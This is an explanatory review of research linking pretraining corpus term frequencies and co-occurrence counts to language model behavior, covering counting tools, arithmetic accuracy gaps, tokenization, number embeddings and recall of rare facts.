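# Linking pretraining term frequency and co-occurrence to language model behavior

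## What corpus counts are and how they are compared with model behavior

Language models learn to produce text by training on very large collections of text, much of it from the web. Researchers have counted what some of these collections contain, such as how often a number occurs or how often a person's name occurs near the name of a city. Some of these counts partly predict what a model gets right. For example, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, found that models did arithmetic more accurately with numbers that were common in their training text. But there are several defensible ways to make such a count, and even a close match between a count and a behavior doesn't explain why the two match.

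Before training starts, software cuts the text into *tokens*, which are whole words or pieces of words. A common word is usually one token, while "hippopotamus" takes several. In *pretraining*, the model predicts the next token of a passage, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to give the actual next token a higher probability. Repeating this across a *pretraining corpus* of hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens produces a *base model*, which can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions. *Post-training* then turns the base model into an assistant. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes this stage for a family of models from Swiss public institutions. It consists of finetuning on example answers, then reinforcement learning on problems whose solutions a program can check, then alignment to preferences between answers. These steps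 add further text, so counts from the pretraining corpus leave out part of what shaped the assistant. The studies of counts described below avoid this problem by testing base models.

### What counts as "together"

*Term frequency* is how often a word, number or name occurs in the corpus. *Co-occurrence* means that two terms appear together within a stated unit of text, and a good deal depends on the unit. Take a document that contains these two sentences:

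> Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. She did most of her research in Paris.

Four units are in common use. A five-word window is the narrowest, followed by the sentence. A *training sequence* is the fixed-length run of tokens that a model processes in one piece, and the widest unit is the whole document. The same passage gives different counts under each:

| Pair of terms | Five-word window | Sentence | Training sequence | Document |
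|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curie, Warsaw | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Curie, 1867 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Curie, Paris | 0 | 0 | 1, or 0 if a cut separates the sentences | 1 |

All of these methods match strings, so they don't link "She" to Curie. The term frequency of "Curie" is 1 in a passage that is entirely about her.

Razeghi and colleagues used the five-word window. They write ω<sub>{23, 18}</sub> for the number of times 23 and 18 fall inside one window. The order of the terms doesn't matter, and the set can include the answer to an arithmetic problem as well as the numbers in the question. A window this small mostly picks up related terms, but it misses many that appear farther apart. Counting by document includes those, but it also counts unrelated terms as co-occurring. The longest document in the Pile, a public corpus of English text, is an encyclopedia of the social sciences with over 28 million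 tokens, and any two names in it would count as a pair.

Most researchers who count pairs want to estimate how often the corpus states a fact. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, treat each co-occurrence of a subject and an object ("France" and "Paris") as a mention of the relation between them, and cite earlier work that found this approximation quite accurate for facts. They trust it less for common-sense relations. For example, a pair count misses text that explains what a historian does without using the phrase "researching history".

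More than 60% of the documents in the Pile are duplicates, largely because its creators deliberately repeated some sources, and about half of the documents in RedPajama, another public corpus, are duplicates too. Whether to count the copies depends on the purpose of the count. A measure of a model's exposure to a sentence should include every copy it trained on, but a measure of how many people independently wrote the sentence should not.

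### Counting in trillions of tokens

The figures on duplicates and on the encyclopedia come from *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023), which built a general set of tools for analyzing corpora and ran it on ten of them. One part is a search engine with an inverted index, which lists the documents that contain each word. To find the documents that mention both Curie and Paris, the engine keeps the documents that appear on both words' lists. The other part reads through the entire corpus, divides the work among many processors, and adds up the partial results. When a tally is too large for memory, such as a count of every distinct ten-word phrase, the software stores short codes in place of the phrases. Two phrases occasionally share a code, so these counts are slightly inexact.

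*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a *suffix array*, which can count exact phrases of any length. A suffix array lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that runs from that position to the end. All occurrences of "born in Warsaw" are therefore next to each other in the list. Two binary searches find the first and last of them, and their places in the list give the count. Each search halves the list at every step, so it needs only about forty steps for a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens. Queries on a corpus of that size took under 20 milliseconds on average, and a phrase of a thousand tokens took no longer than a phrase of two. The older method, a table of all phrases with their counts, would need 28 terabytes for five-token phrases alone, while the index needs 10 terabytes and handles every length. The index also records where each document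 begins and ends, so users can retrieve documents that match several terms joined by AND or OR.

Both tools index the stored corpus, which may differ slightly from what a model trained on. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes models trained on about 300 billion tokens of the Pile, which contains 334 billion under the same tokenizer, so part of the corpus was never used. A second set of Pythia models made about one and a half passes through a 207-billion-token version of the Pile without near-duplicates, so they trained on some passages twice and others once. Biderman and colleagues therefore urge anyone who studies these models to count with the data loader used in training, which reproduces each batch in its original order.

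Merullo and colleagues built a tool that does this for OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. It searched the roughly 2 trillion tokens of OLMo's training batches for about 10,000 terms and counted a co-occurrence whenever two terms fell in the same training sequence. The search took about a day on 900 processors. The researchers then compared the results with document counts from the search index of Elazar and colleagues. The two counts nearly agree, with a correlation of 0.99 and a slope of 0.94 for the best-fit line of batch counts against document counts. The slope is below 1 because many documents are longer than a training sequence and get split, so the document counts include some pairs whose terms fell in different sequences.

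This agreement is reassuring for older work that had only document counts. But it was measured on subjects and objects from factual relations, which writers tend to put close together. The counts could well agree less for terms that usually appear pages apart. Document counts also don't show how often a name has appeared in training by a given step. For that, researchers need the batches up to that step.

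### Setting counts beside behavior

Researchers usually pick a set of terms, count them in the corpus, write test questions that use them, and record the model's accuracy for each term. They then check whether accuracy rises with the count. They can summarize the relationship with a correlation coefficient or with the *performance gap* used by Razeghi and colleagues, which is the mean accuracy on the most frequent tenth of terms minus the mean accuracy on the least frequent tenth. If frequency were unrelated to accuracy, the gap would be about zero.

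The choice of count can change how much the corpus appears to matter. Merullo and colleagues measured how well a linear map inside a model captures a relation, such as country to capital, and compared this measure with three counts from the same corpus. For OLMo, the correlation was 0.82 for co-occurrences of subject and object, 0.66 for subjects alone, and 0.59 for objects alone.

Counts can also serve as predictions in their own right. An *n-gram* is a run of n tokens, and the simplest n-gram model estimates the probability of a next token by dividing one count by another:

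P(next token | context) = count(context followed by token) / count(context)

Liu and colleagues used as context the longest ending of the passage that occurs anywhere in the corpus. With the Pile as corpus, this method predicted the right next token in human-written text 47% of the time, against 29% for a model limited to five tokens. It was good at finishing common phrases and the names of institutions, but poor at recalling facts. They also compared it with Llama 2, a neural model from Meta, and found that the two tended to do well on the same tokens, though the overlap was imperfect. Where Llama 2 gave the true next token almost no probability, the count-based method still predicted it correctly more than 20% of the time. The comparison is loose because Meta has not published Llama 2's training text and the counts came from a different corpus.

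### Which corpora are open to counting

Researchers can compare a model with its own corpus only if they have the corpus, so the field's evidence comes from a small number of model-corpus pairs. GPT-J and Pythia, both connected with the research group EleutherAI, were trained on the Pile. BLOOM, a multilingual model, was trained on ROOTS, and OLMo was trained on Dolma. Other pairings are approximate. For instance, RedPajama reconstructs the data used to train the first LLaMA models, so its counts are at best estimates of those in the original data.

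Fully open models are still appearing. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) audited what developers disclose about pretraining for 41 releases, using a search that closed at the end of August 2026. They class 14 of these as open source or reproducible, including OLMo 3, Marin 32B, K2 V2 and the first Apertus. Two more releases followed that autumn. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) accompanies a model released with its data mixtures and checkpoints from every major training stage. Apertus 1.5 was released with all of its training datasets. Anyone counting terms for its smaller model has to add the counts from two corpora, because that model continued from a version already trained on 15 trillion tokens and was then trained on about 4 trillion more.

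The remaining 27 releases in the audit have public weights but disclose far less about their data. None met the audit's requirement for data that an outsider could reproduce, and only one named its main public datasets in enough detail. Across successive releases in the same family, disclosure scores fell in 11 comparisons and rose in six. All 14 open releases met the reproducibility requirement, but only three broke their corpus down by domain, and none did so adequately by language. Researchers who want to know what is in these corpora therefore usually have to count for themselves.

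Leading commercial developers do not publish their corpora. Elazar and colleagues complained about this in 2023, citing GPT-4 and PaLM 2. In late 2026, Xu and colleagues still describe the most capable models as available only through proprietary interfaces, and fully open models as less capable than even the open-weight ones. The evidence on counts therefore comes from models weaker than those most people use, and how far it applies to stronger models is partly a guess.

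When a training corpus is closed, its term frequencies can be roughly estimated from the model's internal representations. Merullo and colleagues trained a statistical model to do this on OLMo, then applied it to GPT-J, treating GPT-J's training corpus, the Pile, as if it were closed. For the objects of factual relations, about 65% of the estimates fell within a factor of ten of the true count, compared with 31% for always guessing the average. Individual estimates could be far off. The true count for "Princess Diana" was 27,094, but the method gave 5,826 when it started from Prince William and 131 when it started from Prince Harry. The method also requires the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on systems they can reach only through an interface.

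### Prediction, contribution and cause

Suppose a base model continues "Marie Curie was born in" with "Warsaw". One claim is that models complete such sentences correctly more often when the person and the city co-occur often in the corpus. This is a claim about prediction, and a correlation over enough people and cities is enough to support it. Another claim is that a certain biography in the corpus contributed to this particular answer. Correlations over many people cannot establish that, so it calls for *training data attribution*, methods that assign responsibility for an output to particular training examples. A still stronger claim is that the number of co-occurrences caused the model to succeed, meaning that the model would have done worse if the corpus had contained fewer of them and had otherwise been the same.

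One of these claims can be true without the others. Famous people differ from obscure ones in more than how often their names appear, and any of those differences might help a model answer questions about them. A biography may contribute to an answer that the model would have given without it, because hundreds of other documents state the same fact. A property spread thinly over the whole corpus can change behavior even though no single document has much effect. Biderman and colleagues showed such an effect with an *intervention*. They reran the last part of training on the same data in the same order, but with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. The retrained models favored stereotyped answers less often on a test of gender and occupation. Few researchers can afford to rerun pretraining like this, and Merullo and colleagues cite the cost as their reason for making no causal claim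 about their own correlations.

One such causal claim is that lower-quality text about a group of people in the corpus makes the model give worse answers when a request mentions that group. Finding both lower-quality text and worse answers for the same group would not establish this, because the two could have separate causes.

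## Number frequency and accuracy in arithmetic

Arithmetic suits the study of corpus counts because every problem has one right answer, and researchers can write thousands of problems that differ only in their numbers. Razeghi and colleagues used it to examine whether a model that seems to calculate does equally well with common and uncommon numbers. They tested three models from 2021 that were trained on the Pile: GPT-J-6B and two GPT-Neo models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. Small open models are now far better at arithmetic, so the scores below are out of date.

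The researchers wrote 11 sets of problems. Two were plain addition and multiplication, with prompts such as "Q: What is 23 times 18? A:". The first number ran from 0 to 99 and the second from 1 to 50, which gives 5,000 problems for each operation. Two more sets used the same numbers but replaced "plus" or "times" with "#", so the model had to infer the operation from solved examples in the prompt. The other seven were conversions between units of time, such as hours to minutes, with about 100 problems each. Prompts contained 0, 2, 4, 8 or 16 solved examples, and the researchers averaged the results over five random choices of examples.

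They ranked the problems in three ways: by the frequency of the first number alone, of both numbers, and of the first number with the answer. If Ω is the list of frequencies for one of these rankings, each paired with the model's accuracy on the problems that contain those terms, the performance gap is

Δ(Ω) = Acc(Ω<sub>>90%</sub>) − Acc(Ω<sub><10%</sub>)

where the subscripts mark the most and the least frequent tenth of the list. With eight solved examples in the prompt, GPT-J-6B scored as follows:

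| Task | Accuracy (%) | Gap by first number | Gap by both numbers | Gap by first number and answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 42.9 | 74.6 | 80.8 | 86.0 |
| Addition | 89.6 | 16.3 | 26.5 | 29.6 |
| Multiplication written as "#" | 9.4 | 31.3 | 33.2 | 34.7 |
| Addition written as "#" | 19.8 | 31.0 | 44.8 | 45.2 |

Most conversions between units of time also showed large gaps. For years to months, accuracy was 45.4%, and the gap was 55.0 points when problems were ranked by how often the number and the unit occur together. Converting decades to years was the exception, with 99.6% accuracy and no gap. The GPT-Neo models were less accurate than GPT-J, and the problems they solved mostly involved frequent numbers.

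### What the gap measures

Each of the 100 first numbers in the multiplication problems appears in 50 problems and has its own accuracy score. The 74.6-point gap is the average score of the ten numbers that appear most often in the Pile minus the average score of the ten that appear least often. The calculation leaves out the eighty numbers in between. Since scores range from 0% to 100%, the ten most common numbers must have averaged at least 74.6%, and the ten least common at most 25.4%.

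Ranking by first number and answer together gives nearly 5,000 pairs, so each tenth contains about 500 problems. A gap of 86.0 points means the model got at least 86% of the top tenth right and at most 14% of the bottom tenth. The "uncommon" numbers are uncommon only relative to the others, since even the rarest of the 100 numbers occur on the order of millions of times in the Pile, GPT-J's training data.

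The gap depends on how hard the task is for the model. When a model gets almost everything right, the gap can be at most ten times the overall error rate, which happens if every error falls in the bottom tenth. For converting decades to years with eight examples in the prompt, the error rate was 0.4%, so the gap could not have exceeded about four points. With two examples, the model scored 76.5% and the gap was 38.8 points. Razeghi and colleagues suggest that the gap was small with eight examples because the model had learned to append a zero, but they also allow that they may have counted the wrong terms. Accuracy with eight examples was so high that the gap would have been small under either explanation.

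Very low accuracy also makes the gap hard to interpret. Without examples, GPT-J converted days to hours correctly in only one of 100 problems. That problem happened to rank in the top tenth by how often its number, unit and answer occur together, and this alone produced a gap of 10 points. Low accuracy also makes it hard to explain why the gap on the "#" tasks grew as the prompt included more examples. On multiplication written as "#", the gap by first number and answer rose from 14.2 points with two examples to 42.6 with sixteen. Razeghi and colleagues take such increases as a sign that the model was following patterns from pretraining. But accuracy rose from 3.1% to 11.0% over the same range, which also made a larger gap possible.

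### Does a gap show that the model does not reason?

Razeghi and colleagues argue that a model that has learned to multiply should do about as well with 23 as with 24. GPT-J's accuracy was more than 20 points higher with 24, which appears more often in its pretraining data. The researchers take differences like this as evidence against reasoning, and in their conclusion they ask to what extent such models are "actually *reasoning*" when they solve these problems.

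Razeghi and colleagues were partly responding to an earlier defense of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Its developers had searched its training text for exact phrases such as "NUM1 plus NUM2", found few, and concluded that the model was probably not reciting memorized sums. Razeghi and colleagues reply that this search was too narrow, since even the frequency of a single number correlates with accuracy. They recommend against citing a test score as evidence of reasoning without first showing that the score holds up for infrequent terms. They think the absence of an accuracy gap between frequent and infrequent terms is probably necessary for such a claim, but not sufficient.

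However, common numbers are also easier to calculate with. According to *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, small integers, round numbers and common dates dominate the numbers in pretraining text. If most of the ten most common numbers have a single digit, the multiplication gap is largely a comparison of problems like 3 × 18 with problems like 87 × 18. The second takes more steps and more carrying, so even a person who knows long multiplication would get it wrong more often. Difficulty could also help explain why the gap is so much smaller for addition, since adding 87 is only slightly harder than adding 3. Ranking by first number and answer doesn't separate frequency from difficulty, because small answers are likely to be both more common and easier to get right.

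The comparison of 23 with 24 is more convincing because the two numbers are almost the same size. But they differ in more than frequency, since 24 has many small factors and several round products, such as 24 × 25 = 600. Frequency may well explain part of the difference in accuracy.

Even if frequency did cause the whole gap, the model could still have a general but unreliable method that fails more often on numbers that appeared less often in pretraining. The overall accuracy of 42.9% is enough to rule out a *reliable* method for multiplying two-digit numbers. Some of the confusion comes from the paper's results section, which repeatedly calls the correlation an "effect" of frequency. The discussion section describes more accurately what the experiment can support. It states, "We are not making a causal claim here", and warns of confounders that the study did not remove.

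### When the gap appears during training

GPT-J was available only as a finished model, so nobody could see when the correlation arose. Biderman and colleagues could check this with Pythia because they had saved each model many times during training. They repeated the multiplication and addition tests at six of these checkpoints, using the models trained on the Pile with near-duplicates removed. For each checkpoint, they counted number occurrences only in the text the model had already seen. They also chose solved examples whose digits differed from the number under test.

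The table below gives the performance gap by first number for multiplication, with four examples in the prompt. One training step covers about 2 million tokens.

| Training step | 160 million parameters | 1 billion | 2.8 billion | 12 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 | 2.8 | 7.8 | 12.6 | 13.2 |
| 39,000 | 7.0 | 11.8 | 33.6 | 29.0 |
| 65,000 | 4.0 | 12.8 | 34.4 | 47.0 |
| 91,000 | 11.2 | 11.0 | 46.4 | 58.0 |
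| 117,000 | 4.0 | 11.0 | 66.6 | 72.4 |
| 143,000 | 8.6 | 12.8 | 66.0 | 75.6 |

The largest model finishes with a gap almost identical to GPT-J's, while the two smaller models never develop much of one. In Biderman and colleagues' figures, both of the larger models already had gaps of around 30 points at step 39,000, and the gap in the largest one grew at every checkpoint. This looks more gradual than the "phase change" they describe after step 65,000, when they say models with at least 2.8 billion parameters begin to show a correlation that was absent before.

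They call the correlation an emergent property of larger models. A simpler reading is that a gap in accuracy between common and rare numbers can appear only once a model gets some of the problems right. Models with fewer than 1 billion parameters did poorly on addition even late in training and with 16 examples in the prompt, so they had little room to do worse on rare numbers. The gap may therefore grow because larger models have learned the easy problems first and have yet to learn the hard ones.

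All the Pythia models saw the same data in the same order, so differences in training data can't explain why the large ones behave differently from the small ones. But the experiment doesn't solve the main problem with the GPT-J result, which is separating the effect of frequency from that of difficulty. The most common numbers in the first tenth of training are presumably also the most common at the end, and they are small and round throughout. Comparing checkpoints can't separate the two effects because frequency and difficulty hardly change relative to each other. Biderman and colleagues altered the corpus in their pronoun experiment, but not for numbers.

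Biderman and colleagues ran a similar analysis on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. For each question, they counted the training sequences that contained all the important names from the question and its answer, a measure close to the relevant-document counts used in research on rare facts. Accuracy was higher for questions with higher counts, and again mainly the larger models improved as training went on. They suggest that a developer could count how often a fact occurs in the corpus to predict whether a model of a given size is likely to recall it.

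### Tokenization as another explanation

How a tokenizer splits a number affects whether the model gets the arithmetic right. Most tokenizers use *byte pair encoding*, which starts with single characters and repeatedly adds the most frequent adjacent pair in a sample of text to the vocabulary as a new token, until the vocabulary reaches a set size. This method splits numbers inconsistently. Singh and Strouse (2024) point out in *Tokenization counts* that 710 may get its own token while 711 does not.

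GPT-J's tokenizer used this procedure without any special treatment for numbers, so frequency could have affected the model's accuracy indirectly. A common product might be a single token, which the model can produce in one step, while a less common one might take two steps and give the model two chances to make an error. Tokenization would then be part of how frequency affects accuracy rather than a competing explanation.

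Singh and Strouse studied GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose tokenizer has a token for every string of one, two or three digits. It splits longer numbers into groups of three from the left, so 8302080 becomes 830, 208 and 0. Writing the number with commas, as 8,302,080, makes the tokenizer group the digits from the right instead. On sums of numbers with seven to nine digits, commas raised accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 84.4% to 98.9% for GPT-4.

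The higher accuracy with commas might have been a frequency effect, because people usually write large numbers with commas and the model would have seen more of them in that form. To check, Singh and Strouse replaced the commas with unusual separators such as "#" and "$", and accuracy stayed about as high. They also added extra spaces to test whether the model merely benefited from having more tokens to work with, but this didn't improve accuracy.

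The errors followed a pattern. When the answer had more digits than either of the numbers being added, and the numbers were written without commas, GPT-3.5 was right only 8.25% of the time. In nearly all of its wrong answers, the first three digits were correct and the fourth was wrong. The number of carries made no clear difference, although more carries make addition harder for people. Singh and Strouse conclude that the model follows some systematic but flawed procedure, and doubt that it does arithmetic by loosely matching problems to similar ones in its training text. Their evidence weakens the general argument that patterned errors show a model isn't calculating, although it comes from larger models than GPT-J and from a different task.

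They also looked for frequency effects directly. OpenAI has not published the training text of these models, so they used the order in which tokens entered the vocabulary, called the *merge rank*, as a stand-in for frequency. If frequency drove the errors, GPT-3.5 should tend to replace a correct token with a more common one. It did so in 238 of 425 errors without commas, or 56%, compared with the 50% expected by chance. With commas, it did so in 15 of 25. When answers were off by one, the model chose the most common of the three candidate tokens in 7 of 24 cases with commas and 17 of 53 without, about the rate expected by chance. They report "mild to no evidence" of frequency effects.

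Singh and Strouse asked whether *wrong answers* lean toward common tokens, whereas Razeghi and colleagues asked whether models more often solve problems with common *inputs*. Both findings could be true of the same model, so this is not a failed replication of the GPT-J result. Merge rank is also a crude measure, as Singh and Strouse acknowledge, and it reflects the text used to build the tokenizer, which may differ from the text used to train the model.

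### Poorly represented numbers

Each token has an *embedding*, a list of values that the model learns during training to represent it. If a number's embedding doesn't accurately encode its value, the model could make mistakes even with a sound method for adding. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) tested how accurately embeddings encode numbers in open models from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families, which have one token for every integer from 0 to 999. They trained a *probe*, a small separate program that predicts a number's value from its embedding, and tested it on numbers it had not trained on. Earlier probes had done badly. They designed theirs on the assumption that embeddings follow wave-like patterns, and it recovered the exact integer almost every time in most of the models. The exception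 was OLMo 2 32B, which adds very well even though its embeddings don't show the pattern clearly.

The researchers then checked how many arithmetic errors involved a number that the probe had misread. For addition, the share ranged from 41% in OLMo 2 13B to about 1% in Llama 3 3B. Interpreting these shares requires knowing how many problems contain such numbers, which can be worked out for Llama 3 1B. The probe misread four of that model's numbers (0, 4, 977 and 999). The addition problems used numbers from 1 to 499, so only 4 matters there. It appears in about 0.4% of the addition problems, but those problems account for 4.6% of the errors, more than ten times their share. Subtraction used numbers up to 999. About 0.6% of the subtraction problems contain 4, 977 or 999, and they account for 0.4% of the errors, so the misread numbers do not seem to have made subtraction errors more likely.

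Kadlčík and colleagues also adjusted the embeddings of those four numbers to fit the wave pattern and retested the model. The error rate fell from 17.6% to 13.0% on additions involving the four numbers, and from 8.5% to 7.7% on multiplications. Because they changed only these embeddings, this is better evidence of cause than a correlation would be, but it covers only four numbers in one small model.

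Poor embeddings seem to be a source of error separate from low frequency, at least in this model. Rarity doesn't explain the four numbers well, because they include 0 and 4, which can hardly be rare in any corpus, though Kadlčík and colleagues did not count numbers in one.

### Tests on newer models

Newer models add two numbers too accurately for the task to reveal much about frequency. In Kadlčík and colleagues' tests, OLMo 2 7B got 1.12% of additions wrong, and OLMo 2 32B only 0.05%. Because the performance gap can be at most ten times the error rate, it could not exceed about 11 points for the smaller model or half a point for the larger one, whatever role frequency plays. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports similar scores for base models on simple addition, with 99% for OLMo 2 7B and 100% for two Llama 3 models. It also reports that these models process the units, tens and hundreds of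 a number through partly separate pathways, even when the whole number is a single token. A model that processes digits separately depends less on having seen a particular number often, which may partly explain the newer models' accuracy.

Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, related the behavior of newer models to number counts, but they measured the accuracy of the models' next-word probabilities rather than of their arithmetic. For example, one prompt describes someone reaching without looking into a bag of 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones, so the model should give "blue" and "red" almost equal probability as the next word. The models' developers had not published their training text, so the researchers took their counts from Dolma. They compared the error in each model's probabilities with the difference in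 frequency between the two numbers in the prompt.

In all eight base models, a larger difference in frequency correlated with worse probabilities, both for marbles and for a set of similar word problems, with correlations from 0.46 to 0.71. On a third set, which asked for a random number from an interval, the relationship was reversed. Results were mixed for chat models, the versions after post-training. For the four GPT models, a larger difference in frequency correlated with better probabilities for marbles. Lovering and colleagues conclude that frequency effects have persisted as models have grown in scale and performance.

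The size of the numbers could produce much of this pattern on its own. Two numbers that differ greatly in frequency usually differ in size too, which makes the correct probabilities lopsided. The GPT models tended to put most of their probability on whichever color had more marbles, which is closer to the right answer when the bag is more lopsided. These models would therefore appear to benefit from a difference in frequency even if frequency had no influence on them. A model that always split its probability about evenly would show the opposite pattern, as the base models do. Neither Lovering and colleagues' correlations nor those from GPT-J and Pythia separate the two explanations. Separating them would require numbers of similar size and difficulty that differ in frequency, and problems hard enough that current models still get many of them wrong.

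## Co-occurrence and accuracy on rare facts

Arithmetic can't easily show whether frequency itself matters, because common numbers are also easier to calculate with. Factual questions are more promising, because recalling an obscure poet's birthplace takes no more steps than recalling a famous one's. Researchers can count how often a corpus mentions a particular poet together with a particular city, or delete the documents that mention both and retrain the model. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) used both methods in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. The "long tail" is the many facts that each appear only a few times on the web.

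### From a question to a document count

Kandpal and colleagues explain their method with the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?" Searching for the string "Dante" would miss documents that use only the name Alighieri and would pick up other people named Dante. They therefore used *entity linking*, in which software decides which person, place or thing each name in a text refers to and attaches a standard identifier to it. Running it on five corpora totaling 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. For each entity, they stored a list of the documents that mention it.

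They then linked the entities in each test question and its accepted answers. The answer entity is the most common entity among the accepted answers, here Florence. The question entity is the entity in the question that co-occurs most often with the answer entity in the corpus, here Dante. A *relevant document* contains both.

Many documents that contain both names don't mention where Dante was born. To see how often this happens, Kandpal and colleagues drew 300 questions from TriviaQA, picked one relevant document at random for each, and read it. They found that 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, 27% contained something related but not enough, and 40% didn't help. They count the first two groups as successes, which gives a precision of about 60%, but precision is only 33% if just the first group counts.

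Part of the imprecision may come from the rule for choosing the question entity. One TriviaQA question asks which New York building a certain architect designed, and the answer is the Chrysler Building. Far more documents are likely to mention the building with New York than with its architect, so the rule probably picks New York, and most of the documents it counts won't name the architect. Kandpal and colleagues also dropped every question with no relevant documents, because a linking error was the likely cause. Their results therefore leave out facts that the corpus never mentions.

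### Accuracy at different counts

The researchers tested BLOOM models and EleutherAI models of up to 20 billion parameters, using document counts from each model's own training corpus. Each prompt contained four solved questions followed by a new one, and an answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched an accepted one. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25% of TriviaQA questions that had around 10 relevant documents and more than 55% of those that had around 10,000. Accuracy therefore rose by roughly ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in documents, so ten extra documents should noticeably improve accuracy on a fact that has ten but barely change it on one that has 10,000. The pattern was similar on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, and Biderman and colleagues later found it in the Pythia models too.

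Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, repeated the analysis with stricter counts. They used nanochat, a family of small open models trained on FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages. For each question, they retrieved the 100 best-matching documents with a search engine, kept those containing the answer string, and had another language model check whether the surrounding passage answered the question. For Natural Questions, 73.9% of questions had the answer string in at least one retrieved document, and 66.2% still had one after the check. Accuracy more than doubled between questions with 1 to 5 verified documents and those with more than 50, except in models with 561 million parameters, which answered only about 1% of the questions correctly.

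The relationship also holds outside English. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that a fact's frequency strongly predicted whether OLMo recalled it, both across all languages combined and within individual languages. The correlation appeared early in pretraining and grew stronger over time.

Kandpal and colleagues also tried simpler counts, such as the number of documents that mention Florence. Accuracy rises with these counts too, but possibly only because common names appear alongside more of everything else. Questions whose two entities rarely appear in the same document can help test this. Suppose only three documents mention both a minor painter and Florence, where he was born. If the amount of text about Florence helped, a model should do better on this question than on one about an equally obscure painter from a village. But among questions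 with fewer than five relevant documents, Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy correlated with neither the count for the question entity nor the count for the answer entity. Models get few of these questions right, which leaves less variation in accuracy for any count to explain, so this is not a strong test. Still, it suggests that single-name counts predict accuracy mainly because they correlate with the number of documents that mention both names.

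### Whether rare questions are harder

Kandpal and colleagues used human accuracy to test whether questions about obscure subjects are inherently harder, as multiplication with uncommon numbers is. Five annotators had answered each of the Natural Questions items they used, so they treated four of the answers as the key and scored the fifth against it. People were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, where the models were least accurate. The researchers suggest that questions about obscure subjects tend to be simple, and that the Wikipedia pages on those subjects are short and easy to search. When the prompt included the right Wikipedia paragraph, the EleutherAI models also did better on questions with few relevant documents than on those with many.

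So the rare questions aren't badly worded or hard to understand. However, the annotators had the Wikipedia page in front of them, so this tested their reading, not their memory. A fact that is easy to look up can still be hard to produce without the page for reasons other than its count. For example, a common answer is a better guess than a rare one.

Gu and colleagues also got a different result when they supplied a passage. Their models improved but remained more accurate on questions whose answers were frequent in the corpus. Gu and colleagues take this as a sign that the models combine the passage with memorized information. It could equally mean that the frequent questions in their set were easier or came with clearer passages. The human comparison makes a difference in difficulty a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

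### Retraining without the documents

Deleting documents is a more direct test. Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a filtered English web corpus. They then sampled 100 TriviaQA questions from each range of counts (1 to 10 relevant documents, 10 to 100, and so on), deleted every document relevant to any of these questions, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but the difference was small on questions that had few, where both models did badly.

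The deletions removed about 30% of C4. Both models made a single pass through their data, so the second one also trained for 30% fewer steps. Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge that this made it slightly worse overall, and say they account for this by testing only questions whose documents they had removed. That doesn't rule out general weakness as the cause, because a model that is worse at everything loses the most accuracy on common facts, where accuracy was highest to begin with. The missing documents would produce the same pattern. Deleting a random 30% of C4 and testing the same questions would have separated the two explanations. Still, general weakness probably explains only a small part of the drop. The researchers also note that even a fivefold increase in data usually brings only small gains, so losing 30% of it should lower accuracy only slightly.

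It is less clear what the model lost. For a common pair, such as a country and its capital, deleting every document that mentions both removes a large share of the text about either. The second model may then fail because it knows less about the country in general, not because it missed statements of that one fact. The experiment also only compares a model trained on all of the relevant documents with one trained on none of them. It doesn't show that a model trained on 1,000 would have done worse than one trained on 10,000, which the curve for BLOOM seems to imply.

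For rare facts, the experiment has almost no power. The first model already got most of those questions wrong, so removing their documents could hardly lower its score, and with 100 questions in each range, sampling error alone is several points. The causal evidence is therefore strongest for well-documented facts, even though the paper is about rare ones. *Adding* documents about obscure facts would test the claim where it matters most. (Elazar and others had tried in 2022 to estimate such effects by causal inference, without retraining.)

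### How a model encodes a common relation

Accuracy changes with frequency, and Merullo and colleagues asked whether frequency also affects how a model gets from a subject to an object.

When a model reads "Miles Davis plays the", it represents each token at each layer as a long list of numbers. Call the list for "Miles Davis" at a middle layer **s**, and the list at the end of the last layer, from which the model picks "trumpet", **o**. The layers between them carry out a complicated calculation. For some relations, though, a much simpler one gives nearly the same result:

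**o** ≈ W**s** + b

Here W is a fixed table of multipliers and b is a fixed list of numbers to add. The relation is *linearly encoded* if the same W and b work for every musician, taking Miles Davis to the trumpet and Cat Stevens to the guitar. Merullo and colleagues worked out W and b for each relation from eight examples. They then used these to edit the model's representation of one subject so that the model would give another subject's object, such as "guitar" for Miles Davis. The share of edits that succeed measures how linear the encoding is. They call this share "causality", but it refers to the effect of edits inside the model, not the effect of changing the corpus, which they did not do.

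The earlier correlation of 0.82 with subject-object co-occurrence used this measure. The edits succeeded over 90% of the time once the average co-occurrence count for a relation's subjects and objects passed a threshold, which was about 1,000 for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. The smallest model needed the most exposure, although three models are too few to establish a trend. It made little difference when in training a relation reached its threshold. Some relations had passed it by the earliest checkpoint tested, after 41 billion of about 2 trillion tokens, and the model was very likely to encode them linearly by then.

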